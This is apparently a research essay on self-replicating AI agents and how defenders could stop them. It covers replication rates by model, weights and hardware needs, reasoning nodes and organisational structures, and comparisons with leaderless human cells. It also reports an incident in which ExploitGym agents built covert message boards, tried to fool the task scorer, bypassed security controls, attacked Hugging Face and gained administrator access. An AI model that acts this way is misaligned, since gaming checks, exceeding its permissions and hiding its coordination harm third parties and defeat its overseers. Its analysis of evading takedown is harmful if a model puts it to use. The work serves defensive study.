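| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 85 | 0% |
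| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 33% |

The rapid improvement between versions probably matters more than any single figure, especially as newer models have come out since. Claude and GPT could not copy themselves because their makers keep the weights private, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The copy that Claude Opus 4.6 installed therefore did not have Claude's skill, since Qwen had succeeded in only 19% of its own attempts.

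Leaving out refusals also raises some of the success rates. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused the task in 77 of 124 runs, and counting those as failures would reduce its rate to about 7%. Refusals are weak protection against a worm, though, because a person who controls an open model can get around them.

The researchers then tested whether a copy could make another copy. They gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made a third in India, all within 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy passed the original instruction to the next, and no human intervened until the researchers ended the experiment.

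This was a single completed chain, so it doesn't show how often such chains succeed. In a larger set of runs, Air and colleagues saved successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and used them as starting points for the next step. The success rate was 19% at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The decline may not mean the copies were getting worse, because each had the same weights as the one before and the targets differed.

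A population of copies grows only if each copy produces, on average, more than one successor before somebody removes it. A copy that succeeds in a third of its attempts needs more than three attempts to do that, and one that succeeds in 6% needs about 17. The researchers prepared a suitable target for every step, but copies on the open internet would have to find machines that were both vulnerable and powerful enough to run them.

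Guan and colleagues showed a worm spreading through a varied network with computing power that the researchers provided. Air and colleagues showed copies taking their model with them, but only along a chain of easy targets prepared in advance. Neither team removed machines to test whether the remaining copies would recover.

### What a copy needs to keep running

An AI copy first needs the model itself. The size of a weights file is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the space each one takes up, so 405 billion parameters at two bytes each come to about 810 GB. Large open models tend to be between 150 and 800 GB, while the main file of the WannaCry worm was about 3.6 MB. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, one of these models would take between three and 18 hours to transfer, compared with about a third of a second for WannaCry's file.

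A transfer of that size is easier for defenders to notice, but it is not a dependable barrier. Some organisations move huge files every day. Smaller models also exist, including compressed ones of about 20 GB or even 4 GB, but they are generally less capable. Copies don't have to send each other the weights. In some of the runs by Air and colleagues, the agent downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, without any suggestion that it should. Deleting a model from such a library would not affect anyone who already had it.

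A company that keeps its weights private has much more control over AI copies based on its model. The copies would have to steal the weights or keep using the company's service, and the company could close their accounts. For copies that rely on the service, the company would be as much of a weak point as a command server is for a botnet.

Copies also need hardware that can run the model. Guan and colleagues estimate that 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs were shipped in four years, most of them with enough memory for the model they used. Suitable hardware is therefore common worldwide, but a particular office or home network may have none. More ambitious attacks might need tens or hundreds of GPUs working together. Heavy use of expensive chips can also attract the owner's attention, but owners evidently don't always notice, since criminals already steal computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

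Copies that run on hijacked machines need less money, because the owners pay for the hardware and electricity. Copies that rent machines must earn or steal enough to cover the bills, and they need accounts that providers will accept. Banks and large cloud companies check their customers' identities. In tests in 2025, AI agents could navigate cloud services but failed such checks. Later agents may do better, or get help from people, but providers could still close their accounts. Providers could also close stolen accounts once they or the owners notice the extra activity.

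A copy must also keep its methods up to date. Mozi's bots could not do this after their operator left. The worm built by Guan and colleagues partly solves this problem. On the three machines with newly published flaws, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts, but it worked from advisories in a database inside the isolated network. The researchers did not test whether it could keep such a database current for months. They had also written tools for the routine parts of installing a copy, because the model kept making mistakes without them. With these tools, the worm installed itself on 88% of the machines it controlled.

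The worm sometimes rewrote its own code when an attack or installation failed, so it was not limited to what its makers had prepared. Sality's bots could not do that. But a repair that gets one copy past an obstacle is easier than maintaining a whole system as operating systems and defences change. A week is too short to show whether agents can do that maintenance.

### When another machine does the thinking

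Reasoning nodes come closest to reproducing the weakness of command servers. Suppose a worm has infected 20 machines and four of them run the model. If defenders clean those four, the copies on the other 16 can no longer make decisions. The worm's program is still on those machines and can repeat simple actions or keep trying to contact a node, much as Conficker's bots kept calling their server, but it can't plan a new attack.

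The remaining copies could recover if they found another node, but without a model they could only follow instructions already in their program, such as trying a list of alternative nodes. Defenders might read that list on a captured machine, as they did with botnets' lists of servers. If the list contained a working node outside the network, one successful connection could bring all 16 copies back.

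Removing only some of the nodes has much less effect. In the trials by Guan and colleagues, each of the newer GPUs could handle about six requests at a time, so four such nodes could answer 24 at once, enough for all 20 copies. If defenders removed three, the last node would have to serve the remaining 17 copies, six requests at a time. Each copy would then get answers about a third as often as before. The worm would slow down, but it could still use the last node to capture replacements.

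Defenders also need to know which machines to remove. If they cleaned ten of the 20 at random, the chance of removing all four nodes would be

(10 × 9 × 8 × 7) / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17) ≈ 4%.

Targeted removal has the same advantage over random removal here as it does in peer-to-peer networks. Defenders should be able to find the nodes more easily than by searching blindly, because a copy on a weak machine has to know where to send its questions. In the trials, defenders could have followed the requests from one infected machine to the next until they reached the starting machine. With several layers of relays, the search would be more like the one for Emotet's upper servers, which took cooperation between police forces in different countries.

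A worm could avoid this weakness by installing the model on every machine it infects, as Air and colleagues had their agents do. But it could then spread only to machines that can run the model. In the network of 33, that would have limited it to the five GPU machines. Sharing a model lets a worm spread to more machines, but most of its copies then can't work without the few machines that run the model.

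This trade-off will ease if capable models get smaller. In recent years, a single gaming GPU has been able to run models about as good as the best ones from six to 12 months earlier. If ordinary laptops and phones could run a model good enough to plan attacks, a worm might have hardly any weak copies. It is unclear how soon this would happen, because small models can keep particular skills while losing much of the general ability an agent needs to deal with surprises.

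### Six ways to organise copies

A worm can make its decisions in one place or many, which affects what defenders could remove. The table includes some structures familiar from botnets and others that require copies able to make decisions. A "controller" in these structures can be a person or another agent.

| Structure | How it works | What defenders could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised | One controller, or a small group of them, directs every copy | The controller, or the addresses that copies use to find it |
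| Tiered | Intermediate controllers pass decisions from the top to groups of copies | The top level, or the intermediate controllers that connect it to the groups |
| Peer-to-peer | Copies pass on decisions from a hidden controller | The controller, or the links between copies |
| Autonomous | Each copy works alone from the goal it had at release | Each copy's model or computing power, one machine at a time |
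| Swarm | Copies make joint decisions, for example by voting | Shared reasoning nodes, or the connections that copies use to agree |
| Changing | Copies switch from one structure to another as conditions change | Resources that they need in every structure, such as weights and computing power |

Cutwail had centralised control, Emotet had tiered control and GameOver Zeus was peer-to-peer. Stuxnet came close to being autonomous on networks without an internet connection, although its rules were fixed in advance. An AI agent in the same position could change its methods while pursuing the same goal. Defenders would have no controller traffic to intercept, but the agent would have to get everything it needed from machines it could reach.

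A controller may be easier to replace when it is an AI agent. Another copy with the same weights could take over its job if it has the necessary records and the other copies accept it. Seizing a centralised controller might therefore interrupt AI copies for less time than it would a botnet whose operator has to build a new server. But a defender who could pose as the controller might direct all the copies at once.

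The swarm fits the central argument best because no copy has authority over the rest. But a swarm whose copies divide the decisions among themselves can still depend on one place to run the model. The worm built by Guan and colleagues divided decisions this way, with copies that worked separately and shared passwords they had found. During the main trials, however, all its reasoning passed through one machine. To judge whether such a worm has a weak point, defenders would need to trace its requests to the model as well as the messages between its copies.

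The changing structure may be the hardest to counter by targeting communication. Defenders might learn how copies find their controller, only for the copies to switch to passing messages among themselves. But the model would still have to run somewhere, and changing structures would not reduce the computing power it needs. The copies would also risk losing contact with one another at every change.

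### No single point of control

Guan and colleagues conclude that the worm has no single point of control that defenders could take offline to interrupt its spread. This could well be true of the intended design, which has several reasoning nodes, but the worm could still have multiple points of control. GameOver Zeus also had no single server whose seizure would stop it, yet defenders beat it by closing all its channels in one operation.

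Security researchers use the term "cut set" for a group of controls that together block every route of attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* applies the idea to hidden instructions that could turn many AI agents destructive at once. Such instructions might arrive with the original software, enter an agent's memory later or spread from one agent to another. Scanning the software would block only the first route, so a cut set must also include controls for the other two.

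Suppose an AI copy can get its model's decisions from any of three reasoning nodes, and can reach them only through two network connections. Removing one node or one connection achieves little. Defenders can stop the copy from getting decisions by removing all three nodes or closing both connections. More generally, they must remove every available source of at least one thing the copy needs.

Timing affects which dependencies defenders could cut to stop the copies. Blocking all sources of weights would prevent new nodes from starting, but existing nodes would already have the model. Closing the accounts that pay for rented machines would stop those machines once the provider switched them off, but it wouldn't affect stolen ones, so defenders would have to find both kinds if a worm used both.

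The number of reasoning nodes also matters. If defenders have a 90% chance of finding each node, and finding one doesn't help them find another, their chance of finding all *n* nodes is 0.9^*n*, which is about 66% for four nodes and 12% for 20. In practice, one captured node might lead to others, which would improve the defenders' odds. But if a single node survives and can still make copies, they may have to start again.

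Different kinds of infected machine can also jointly sustain an infection that would die out in any one kind alone. *Compositional Threat Analysis* gives an invented example with two groups of agents. On average, an infected agent infects fewer than one other agent in its own group. But the groups also infect each other, so the infection grows by a factor of 1.092 in each generation. Isolating the agents and stopping the infection from persisting reduces the factor to 0.381, and the infection dies out.

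A worm with reasoning nodes could show a similar effect, although the example concerns infections through messages and memory. Copies on weak machines would help the worm reach machines with GPUs, and new reasoning nodes would let it support more copies on weak machines. A defender who looked at either kind alone might conclude that the outbreak would die out on its own. The example also suggests that defenders can stop the growth by separating the two kinds, without eliminating either.

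Weak copies are easier to cut off from GPU machines on some networks than on others. Every machine in the trials could reach every other, which Guan and colleagues describe as a worst case. If the GPU machines had been in a separate section that office computers and cameras couldn't contact, many weak copies would have had no node to send requests to. Cutting off computing power and money more widely would require providers as well as network owners to cooperate.

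### Whether early copies could sustain themselves

The first agents able to run long attacks alone would probably have trouble sustaining themselves. They would have to replace the machines and accounts they lost, deal with technical failures and pay for anything they couldn't steal, while trying to avoid notice. If one of these tasks went badly, the copies could run out of computing power before doing much damage. An operator who still controlled them could help with these tasks, but defenders could then look for the operator too.

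The results from Guan and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how long a reasoning node would need to survive to replace itself. They had 30 GPUs for 15 trials, or two per trial. Under the assumptions used earlier, the worm would have set up about 2.4 new nodes in seven days, using 14 GPU-days, or about six per new node. Defenders who removed a node after three days would usually do so before it had replaced itself.

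That estimate assumes that vulnerable GPU machines are within reach and undefended, so the time needed would probably be longer in real conditions. Replacing nodes would also become harder once the copies had taken the easy machines. But a better model could shorten the time by making fewer mistakes and needing fewer requests for each attack. The rise from 6% to 81% between two versions of Claude released nine months apart shows how quickly one part of the calculation can change.

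Defenders are not always quick either. Owners left Code Red and Conficker on their machines for months or years, often because nothing prompted them to check. Copies that used a GPU only while its owner was asleep might last longer than six days, although they would get less work done. Copies with no rent to pay could be reduced to a few neglected machines and still survive.

The number of copies grows only if each node leaves more than one successor on average, so small changes near that threshold can have large effects. After ten generations, 100 nodes would shrink to about 35 at 0.9 successors per node but grow to about 260 at 1.1. A slightly better model, or owners taking an extra day or two to notice, could make that difference, so defenders might get little warning before copies that had been dying out began to persist.

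## What happens when human groups lose their leaders

Governments have killed and arrested the leaders of armed groups for decades, a practice known as decapitation. Armed groups have lost leaders hundreds of times. Some collapsed soon afterwards, while others carried on under a new leader. These cases help in judging a headless population of AI agents, because nobody has observed one over several years. Such a population has many copies but no operator, and no single copy whose loss stops the rest.

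### Whether groups collapse

The political scientist Jenna Jordan published a large study of decapitation, *When Heads Roll*, in 2009. University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads* reports that she examined 298 incidents since 1945 and found that decapitation succeeded in 17% of them, meaning that the group collapsed within two years. The 17% is a share of incidents, so a group that survived the loss of three leaders and collapsed after losing a fourth would count as three failures and one success. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2010), 70% of groups that had not lost a leader collapsed, a higher rate than among those that had. Jordan concluded that decapitation could even prolong a group's life.

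Two studies in one 2012 issue of the journal *International Security* reached the opposite conclusion. *Targeting Top Terrorists* (Price, 2012) followed 207 terrorist groups from 1970 to 2008 and counted a group as ended after two years without violence. Of the 131 groups whose leader the authorities had killed or captured, 93 had ended (71%), compared with 44 of the other 76 (58%).

That simple comparison probably understates the effect, because a group that lasts longer has more years to lose its leader. Price therefore used a survival model, which compares groups' risk of ending from one year to the next. In this model, groups that had lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end, depending on how long he assumed the effect lasted. For a group with a 5% chance of ending in a given year, losing its leader would raise that chance to between 17% and 29%.

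The effect was strongest in young groups. Price's estimate of how much a leader's loss multiplies the risk is

e^(2.17 − 0.073*t*),

where *t* is the group's age in years. The multiplier is 8.8 for a new group, 4.2 after ten years and 2.0 after twenty. Price writes that there may be no effect at all by twenty years. The formula itself still gives a doubled risk at that age, so he is presumably allowing for the uncertainty of the estimate, which rests on few old groups.

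Governments may go after leaders mainly when they are already winning or losing, so whatever follows might have happened anyway. To address this problem, *Does Decapitation Work?* (Johnston, 2012) compared 46 successful attempts to remove leaders with 72 failed ones, on the assumption that luck often decided whether an attempt succeeded. The Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, for example, reportedly drank half a cup of coffee that a team working for the US Army had poisoned, and became only slightly ill. The Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev escaped a car bomb because his travel plans changed and he rode with another driver.

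Johnston studied attempts to remove leaders in 90 guerrilla campaigns between 1975 and 2003. Campaigns were 27 percentage points more likely to end in a year when an attempt succeeded than in a year when one failed, and governments were 32 points more likely to win. These effects are large, since in an average year only about 9% of campaigns ended and governments won about 5%. But the estimates rest on about 100 observations, so the true figure for campaigns ending could plausibly be from 12 to 43 points.

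A later study of civil wars, summarised in Peace Science Digest, also found that wars were more likely to end after rebels lost their leader. However, governments were no more likely to win. Unless the government had won militarily, there was a good chance that the rebels would regroup and fight again, much as botnets returned when their operators rebuilt them.

### Why the studies disagree

Price objects that a two-year limit is too strict, because the damage from losing a leader may take longer to destroy a group. In *Article Review 15* (2012), Jordan replies that about 30% of the groups in his data that lost a leader ended within two years. If a group ends ten years after losing its leader, something else may have ended it. Both objections are reasonable, but the time limit can't explain the whole disagreement, because Price ran a version of his model in which the effect lasted only two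 years, and decapitation still made groups more likely to end.

The choice of groups probably matters more. Among groups that never lost a leader, 70% collapsed in Jordan's data, while 58% ended in Price's. Price generally excluded groups with fewer than four attacks or no fatal ones, since many of these disappear quickly even when nobody targets their leaders. Including more of them would make leaving a group alone look effective.

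Johnston's cases differ again, because he studied guerrilla campaigns, whether or not the guerrillas attacked civilians. Jordan also points out that Johnston and Price counted only the top leaders, whose loss is likely to do the most damage, although governments often target people lower down. Texas National Security Review's *No Silver Bullets* notes that the features that make a terrorist group resilient also make it look more like an insurgency. A researcher who sorts groups into the two types may therefore be partly sorting them by resilience, which can affect the results.

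The studies agree most about the effect of a group's age, though not completely. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Can al-Qaida Survive Bin Ladin's Death?* reports that groups under ten years old were the most likely to collapse, and that for groups between 20 and 30 years old, decapitation was 20% less effective than doing nothing. Price also found that older groups withstood decapitation better. Johnston, by contrast, found signs that it had a larger effect in older campaigns, but he split campaigns into only two age groups, at ten years, and Jordan suspects that finer categories might have changed the result.

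In *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark* (2014), Jordan attributes some groups' resilience to their bureaucracy and community support. Older and larger groups tend to have clearer rules for choosing a successor, and supporters can replace what the group has lost. She later tested this explanation on more than 1,000 decapitations across 180 groups in a book discussed in Texas National Security Review (2021). However, Price found no significant difference between large and small groups.

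Religious groups were the most resistant to decapitation in Jordan's 2009 study, but in Price's data they were far more vulnerable to losing a leader than nationalist groups, though less likely overall to end. Of the 36 religious groups that lost a leader, 16 ended, compared with three of the 17 that did not.

What the leader was still doing for the group could explain many of these results. Freeman (2014), in *A Theory of Terrorist Leadership and its Consequences for Leadership Targeting*, argues from cases in Algeria, Peru and Japan that decapitation works best when the group still depends on its leader for essential functions. Abimael Guzmán, who led the Shining Path guerrillas in Peru, feared a coup and trained none of his lieutenants to replace him. His capture in 1992 crippled the movement. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo relied on its leader to explain its complicated beliefs, and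 its membership fell by more than 90% in the decade of his arrest.

Drug cartels are also violent and secretive, but Price argues that their leaders are easier to replace because money attracts successors and nobody needs to inspire the members. The cocaine trade continued after the authorities killed the Colombian trafficker Pablo Escobar in 1993. A leaked US customs report from 2010 concluded that removing important cartel figures had no effect on the drug trade.

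Price's explanation accounts for the difference between terrorists and cartels, but Jordan objects that it treats all terrorist groups as dependent on inspiring leaders and so can't explain why many survive. Overall, the evidence suggests that losing a leader often harms a young group with no successor ready, but does much less harm to an organisation that has already made the leader's work routine.

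### Cells with no leader to lose

Some movements try to avoid decapitation by having no leader. Louis Beam, an American white supremacist and former Ku Klux Klan leader, popularised this idea in his essay "Leaderless Resistance", written in 1983 and republished in 1992. He thought a pyramid-shaped organisation was too easy to infiltrate, since one informer near the top could expose everyone below.

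Many secret organisations limit that danger by dividing members into cells, small groups that know little about one another but still take orders from a centre. Beam proposed removing the centre. Individuals and small groups would act independently. They would need no orders because they shared the same beliefs and could follow the same news. AI copies that each work alone from the goal they had at release are organised in much the same way.

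The evidence that decentralised movements survive better is weak. Johnston finds little proof that they stand up better to governments, and suggests they may be weaker because their cells find it difficult or dangerous to communicate. Jordan answers that in her case studies, groups that were already decentralised did withstand the loss of a leader better, but she accepts that being forced to decentralise after losing a leader could weaken a group. Price compared groups that had one leader with groups that had several and found no significant difference, but he called this a weak measure of structure.

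AI copies designed to work without a controller may cope much better than copies that have always taken orders and suddenly stop receiving them.

The case that independent cells struggle with large operations is clearer. Suppose a movement has 100 members in 20 cells of five. An informer in one cell can expose only 5% of the movement. But an attack that needs 20 people requires four cells to meet, and then one informer can expose 20%. If the cells never meet, the movement is safer but can't carry out the attack, even though it has five times as many people as the attack needs.

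Johnston cites the political scientist Daniel Byman's observation that Israel's killing of leaders of the Palestinian group Hamas made the group's attacks less deadly but more frequent. Hamas might have lost the ability to organise large attacks while its members could still carry out small ones, although other explanations are possible.

Isolated cells also go without help from allies. In Price's study, groups with allies were up to 52% less likely to end than groups without them. Allies can share money and information, but cells in Beam's scheme could do this only by making the contacts he wanted them to avoid.

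Discipline is harder to measure, but several cases suggest that it suffers when a group loses central control. After German police arrested Andreas Baader of the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, nobody gained the same authority, and rival leaders divided the organisation. Jordan warns, according to The Wilson Quarterly, that groups may become more lethal after losing a leader as younger, more radical people take over. Retaliation also takes only a few members. Jordan attributes four bus bombings that killed more than 50 people to the assassination of Yahya Ayyash, Hamas's chief bomb maker.

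Some groups take serious risks to keep control. Al-Qaeda in Iraq kept bureaucratic records even though its enemies could capture and use them. Jordan explains that bureaucracy can make a group more efficient and more credible to local people. A movement of independent cells avoids this risk, but it cannot check what its members do with money or weapons, or stop an attack that would turn supporters against it.

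The separation that makes cells hard to destroy together also makes it hard for them to pool resources, plan large operations or restrain one another. A movement can ease these problems by connecting its cells, but each connection gives the authorities another route into the movement.

### How AI copies differ from human cells

Price argues that for decapitation to work, the leader must be both important and hard to replace. The second condition is much less likely to hold for AI copies, since another copy with the same weights could take over from a lost leader if it had the necessary records. Copies also don't need a charismatic figure to persuade them to take part.

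If every copy has the leader's records, such as passwords and the locations of other copies, any copy can take over immediately, but defenders who capture one machine may learn about all the rest. If only the leader has the records, losing it could leave the other copies unable to find one another. Human groups face the same choice between secrecy and easy succession, and faster copying doesn't remove it.

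Copies have a greater advantage in passing on knowledge. The Sri Lankan insurgent leader Rohana Wijeweera planned his group's operations personally, and after his capture his subordinates failed to carry them out. An AI copy can give another copy its exact instructions, tools and notes, as the copies in the chain from Canada to India did with their original instruction. But a cell that works in complete isolation can't share a useful method it finds until it makes contact with other cells. It can still read public information, as Beam expected his followers to do.

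Copies also need no recruits. Killing a popular leader can attract new members to a human group or frighten them away, but the number of copies depends on how many machines they can use.

Human groups also have to worry about informers. Johnston notes that a leader's own followers may secretly give governments the intelligence they use to find him. An AI copy has no family to protect and would not want a reward, so defenders would lose a valuable source. But a captured copy could reveal more than a prisoner. Defenders could run it repeatedly in a closed laboratory, changing its surroundings each time to see how it reacts. If other copies use the same model and instructions, the results would help predict their behaviour too.

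That similarity is probably the copies' greatest disadvantage. People in separate cells have different habits and make different mistakes, but copies of one model may choose similar hiding places or leave similar traces, and a trick that fools one may fool most of them. Defenders with a 90% chance of finding each of 20 cells would find them all only about 12% of the time if the searches were independent, but 90% of the time if the same trace exposed every cell. Real cells would fall between these extremes, since they might use different models or adapt to different machines.

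AI cells also differ from human ones in the hardware they need. Members of a human cell can keep ordinary jobs and do nothing suspicious for a year. An AI copy can also lie dormant as a file, but it can't act without a machine that can run the model. At one byte per parameter, a ten-trillion-parameter model would take up 10,000 GB. A server with eight 80 GB data-centre GPUs has 640 GB of GPU memory, so a single cell would need 16 such servers just to hold the model. The most capable cells might therefore also be the easiest to notice.

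### Would they be as hard to remove as insurgents?

In 2024, some AI safety researchers argued that agents with roughly human abilities could be very hard to eliminate if they split into dozens or hundreds of cells. Each cell would work out its own security, so that finding one would not expose the others. The researchers compared the agents to insurgencies and hacker networks, which often survive expensive efforts to destroy them. They added that GPUs are spread around the world and that some countries might enforce controls less strictly than others.

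They argued only that shutting down every cell might be difficult even if governments made a serious effort. They did not predict that such agents would gain a large share of the world's computing power or cause a disaster simply by multiplying.

Critics replied that agents become easier to detect as they do more work. They thought it might be hard to stop agents from making money through crime, but relatively easy to stop them from spending it on large amounts of computing power. Agents with few GPUs would also struggle to keep up with AI companies that had far more. The critics expected that if governments could agree to slow those companies down, they could also agree to restrict the agents' access to hardware.

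Supporters of the argument doubted that restrictions would be so complete, because small purchases and rentals are hard to track. They also worried that a slowdown would hold back law-abiding companies while giving the remaining agents time to improve. The two sides were partly answering different questions, since controls could keep the agents' numbers and resources low without removing all of them, as happened with the old worms that kept circulating on neglected machines.

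The record of insurgencies gives the comparison some support, because governments often fail to defeat armed groups quickly. If 9% of the campaigns in Johnston's data had ended each year, just over half would have lasted more than seven years. But most of those campaigns had leaders, and Johnston did not measure whether independent cells lasted longer, so his data don't show how much a lack of central control helps groups survive.

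The reasons insurgencies last may also not apply to AI copies. Jordan emphasises support from the community, which can provide shelter, money and new members. Guerrillas may also have neighbours who refuse to give them away. A copy on a hijacked machine has an unwitting host who would probably remove it if they noticed it, and a copy on a rented machine depends on a company that can close the account.

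The comparison with human groups would be stronger if people helped the agents, for pay or out of conviction. These helpers could buy equipment, pass identity checks and replace machines that defenders had removed. But the agents would then also depend on people who could be arrested or inform on them.

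## Whether AI copies coordinate without a leader

People working in separate cells can stay hidden, but they struggle to pool their efforts. The best evidence on whether AI copies can do better comes from an accident at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must exploit a particular software flaw to retrieve a secret code. The agents ran in separate closed environments, and OpenAI did not intend them to communicate. However, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a public library of AI models.

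*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events of 7 to 13 July from the messages and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model that OpenAI had not planned to release, and the rest were copies of its public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

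The agents looked for help because many of their tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board were among these. Per task, the unsolved ones came up about 47 times as often as the others.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the secret codes without breaking into anything. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each code. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about that scorer. Many agents also tried to bypass security controls or disguise how they had obtained their answers.

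### How the board began

All the agents installed software through the same internal service, where they could see traces of one another's activity. On 8 July, one agent found that it could create folders in the service's storage. Seven hours later, it had concluded that its task was impossible, so it created a folder whose name was a request for help.

Other agents were searching the same service for a way out of their own tasks. They found the folder and replied by creating more folders. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The agent that started the exchange apparently didn't realise it had done so, and believed that they had all discovered messaging at the same time.

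Some agents had started another board about five hours earlier, using a different feature of the service, but far fewer agents used it. No one chose which board would become the main one, but agents joined the board they came across, and each new message made it more useful to those who arrived later.

### Roles and succession

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent introduced itself. It had the same task as the founder but a much larger remaining budget of computing power from OpenAI. The founder decided to pass on its work and sent the new agent a file of notes and unfinished projects.

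The successor divided the search for a way to fool the scorer into several projects and assigned work to hundreds of agents, some of which passed parts of it to others. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the successor sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to the successor.

The agents had no appointed leader, but some had more influence than others. Leadership went to agents that had time, information and a plan, and it shifted as the work changed. When the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, the first agent to run its own commands there became one of the main coordinators, and the founder's successor played a smaller part.

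The handover supports the idea that a copy can replace a leader if it has the leader's records. Unlike Guzmán of the Shining Path, this founder prepared a successor, using only a few messages. But the founder was still running and chose to hand over its role, so this was closer to a planned succession than to the sudden loss of a leader.

A large share of the agents stopped at once around 01:30 on 12 July. By early that day, all eleven of the main coordinators that investigators had identified were gone. The cause is unknown, though an outside process probably shut the agents down. Activity on the board fell sharply, but by 13 July another agent was coordinating an effort against OpenAI's own software service, and agents gained administrator access to it.

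The effect of losing the coordinators is hard to judge, because many ordinary participants disappeared with them and the attack had found little of use. Still, a new coordinator was at work within about a day, and it could draw on tools and findings that earlier agents had left on the board.

### Why some agents gave up their own runs

Some of the agents' projects needed experiments that could ruin the task of the agent running them. An agent might crash the software it was supposed to break into, to see whether an easier version would load in its place. Another might leave a program running after submitting its answer so that the others could learn how the scorer worked, even though it would never see the result itself.

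The successor appointed recruiters to find volunteers. They looked for agents that had little budget left or considered themselves "poisoned", meaning that the agents had already seen their secret code and expected the scorer to disqualify them. One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay for two hours. A recruiter reminded it that it had nothing to lose and that the result could save hundreds of others. It appears to have gone ahead after reasoning that fairness required it to keep its word.

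These volunteers were the easiest to recruit because they believed they had little to lose. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of passing its task, and an experiment that would end its run would raise each of 300 other agents' chances by 0.1 percentage points. The group would gain 0.3 passes and lose 0.2 on average, so an agent that cared equally about every copy would volunteer, but one that cared only about its own score would refuse. A poisoned agent believes its chance is already close to zero, so it could agree even if it cared very little about the others.

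The sacrifices of poisoned agents are therefore weaker evidence of altruism than they first appear. The agent that invented the reporting program had more to lose, and it removed its own version minutes before submitting its answer because it judged the risk to its task too high. Another agent still had a very large budget when the others urged it to end its run. It hesitated, then concluded "Sacrifice rational" after deciding that its own prospects were already poor.

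Agents often helped when they had nothing to gain, for example by posting discoveries that were of no use for their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of agents benefiting from the shared work without contributing to it. But most of the cooperation also served the agents' own interests. An AI classifier reviewed 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and found that 97 wanted information about the scorer, while only 21 mentioned helping the others or returning a favour. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

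OpenAI's training probably encouraged this behaviour. The company trains its models to share work through an official tool, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) suggests that the models kept this habit when the tool was switched off. During one training run that contributed to the research model, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, became more frequent. A model without such training might be less likely to help strangers.

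### The board as a command server

The board did most of the jobs that a command server does for a botnet, but no operator owned it.

| Job | Cutwail's command server | The agents' board |
|---|---|---|
| Making contact | Bots carried a list of server addresses | Agents came across it in a service they all used |
| Giving tasks | The server sent each bot its work | Any agent could assign work, and any agent could refuse |
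| Updating methods | The server sent new versions | Agents shared tools and discoveries as files |
| Collecting results | Bots reported to the server | Agents posted results for everyone to read |
| Avoiding duplication | The server crossed off addresses it had assigned | Agents claimed work and asked others to wait |

The agents shared authority, but most of their communication passed through one service. Whoever controlled it could read or delete messages, or post false ones. Until 13 July, nothing prevented an agent or a defender from using another agent's name. That morning, one agent admitted to accidentally impersonating another and setting off an action nobody wanted.

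The agents responded by adopting digital signatures. GameOver Zeus had one key, held by its operators, but here each agent made its own, so losing one key holder would not have stopped the others from sending signed messages. At least 19 agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day. But a signature proved only that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name, and a defender could have claimed a name too. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

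False orders might well have worked on the agents OpenAI describes. One agent planned to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but paused to ask for permission because this could cause real harm. Another agent, which had no more authority than the first, then posted permission to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent dropped its objection.

By contrast, one agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first obeyed. A defender posing as a trusted agent might have used such vetoes to slow the attack, although the agents didn't always obey them.

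The agents also built a more traditional command channel. OpenAI explains that once the agents had captured machines at Hugging Face, they installed a program that repeatedly fetched commands from a public dataset and uploaded the results there. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes another channel made from text-sharing and file-sharing sites. The captured machines could not choose their own steps as the agents could, so the agents had to send them orders, as a botnet's operator would. Blocking that channel would have cut off the machines without stopping the agents.

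### What happened when OpenAI removed a board

OpenAI had already erased one board by accident. During training in May, an agent left a note in the software service asking for a missing file, and other agents found such notes and added their own. By 4 July, the agents were generating so much traffic that the service crashed. OpenAI investigated, rebuilt the service and tightened access to it, which also wiped the messages.

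The first agents in the investigators' records started on the evening of 7 July, after OpenAI resumed its tests. Within 20 hours, agents were exchanging messages through the service again. The old board had used file contents, so the founder of the new one had to find a different method and used folder names.

Wiping the board removed what the agents had written, but the model kept what it had learned. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were using the earlier board, and the company thinks this probably made the idea of building another board more obvious. These agents could look for a new channel, whereas a botnet that loses its command server has to rely on whatever backup its author included.

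The agents also had other channels. OpenAI estimates that at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through the service was on the main board. The rest used other features of the same service, and some agents exchanged files through outside websites. If OpenAI had closed only the main board, the agents would presumably have used these other channels more.

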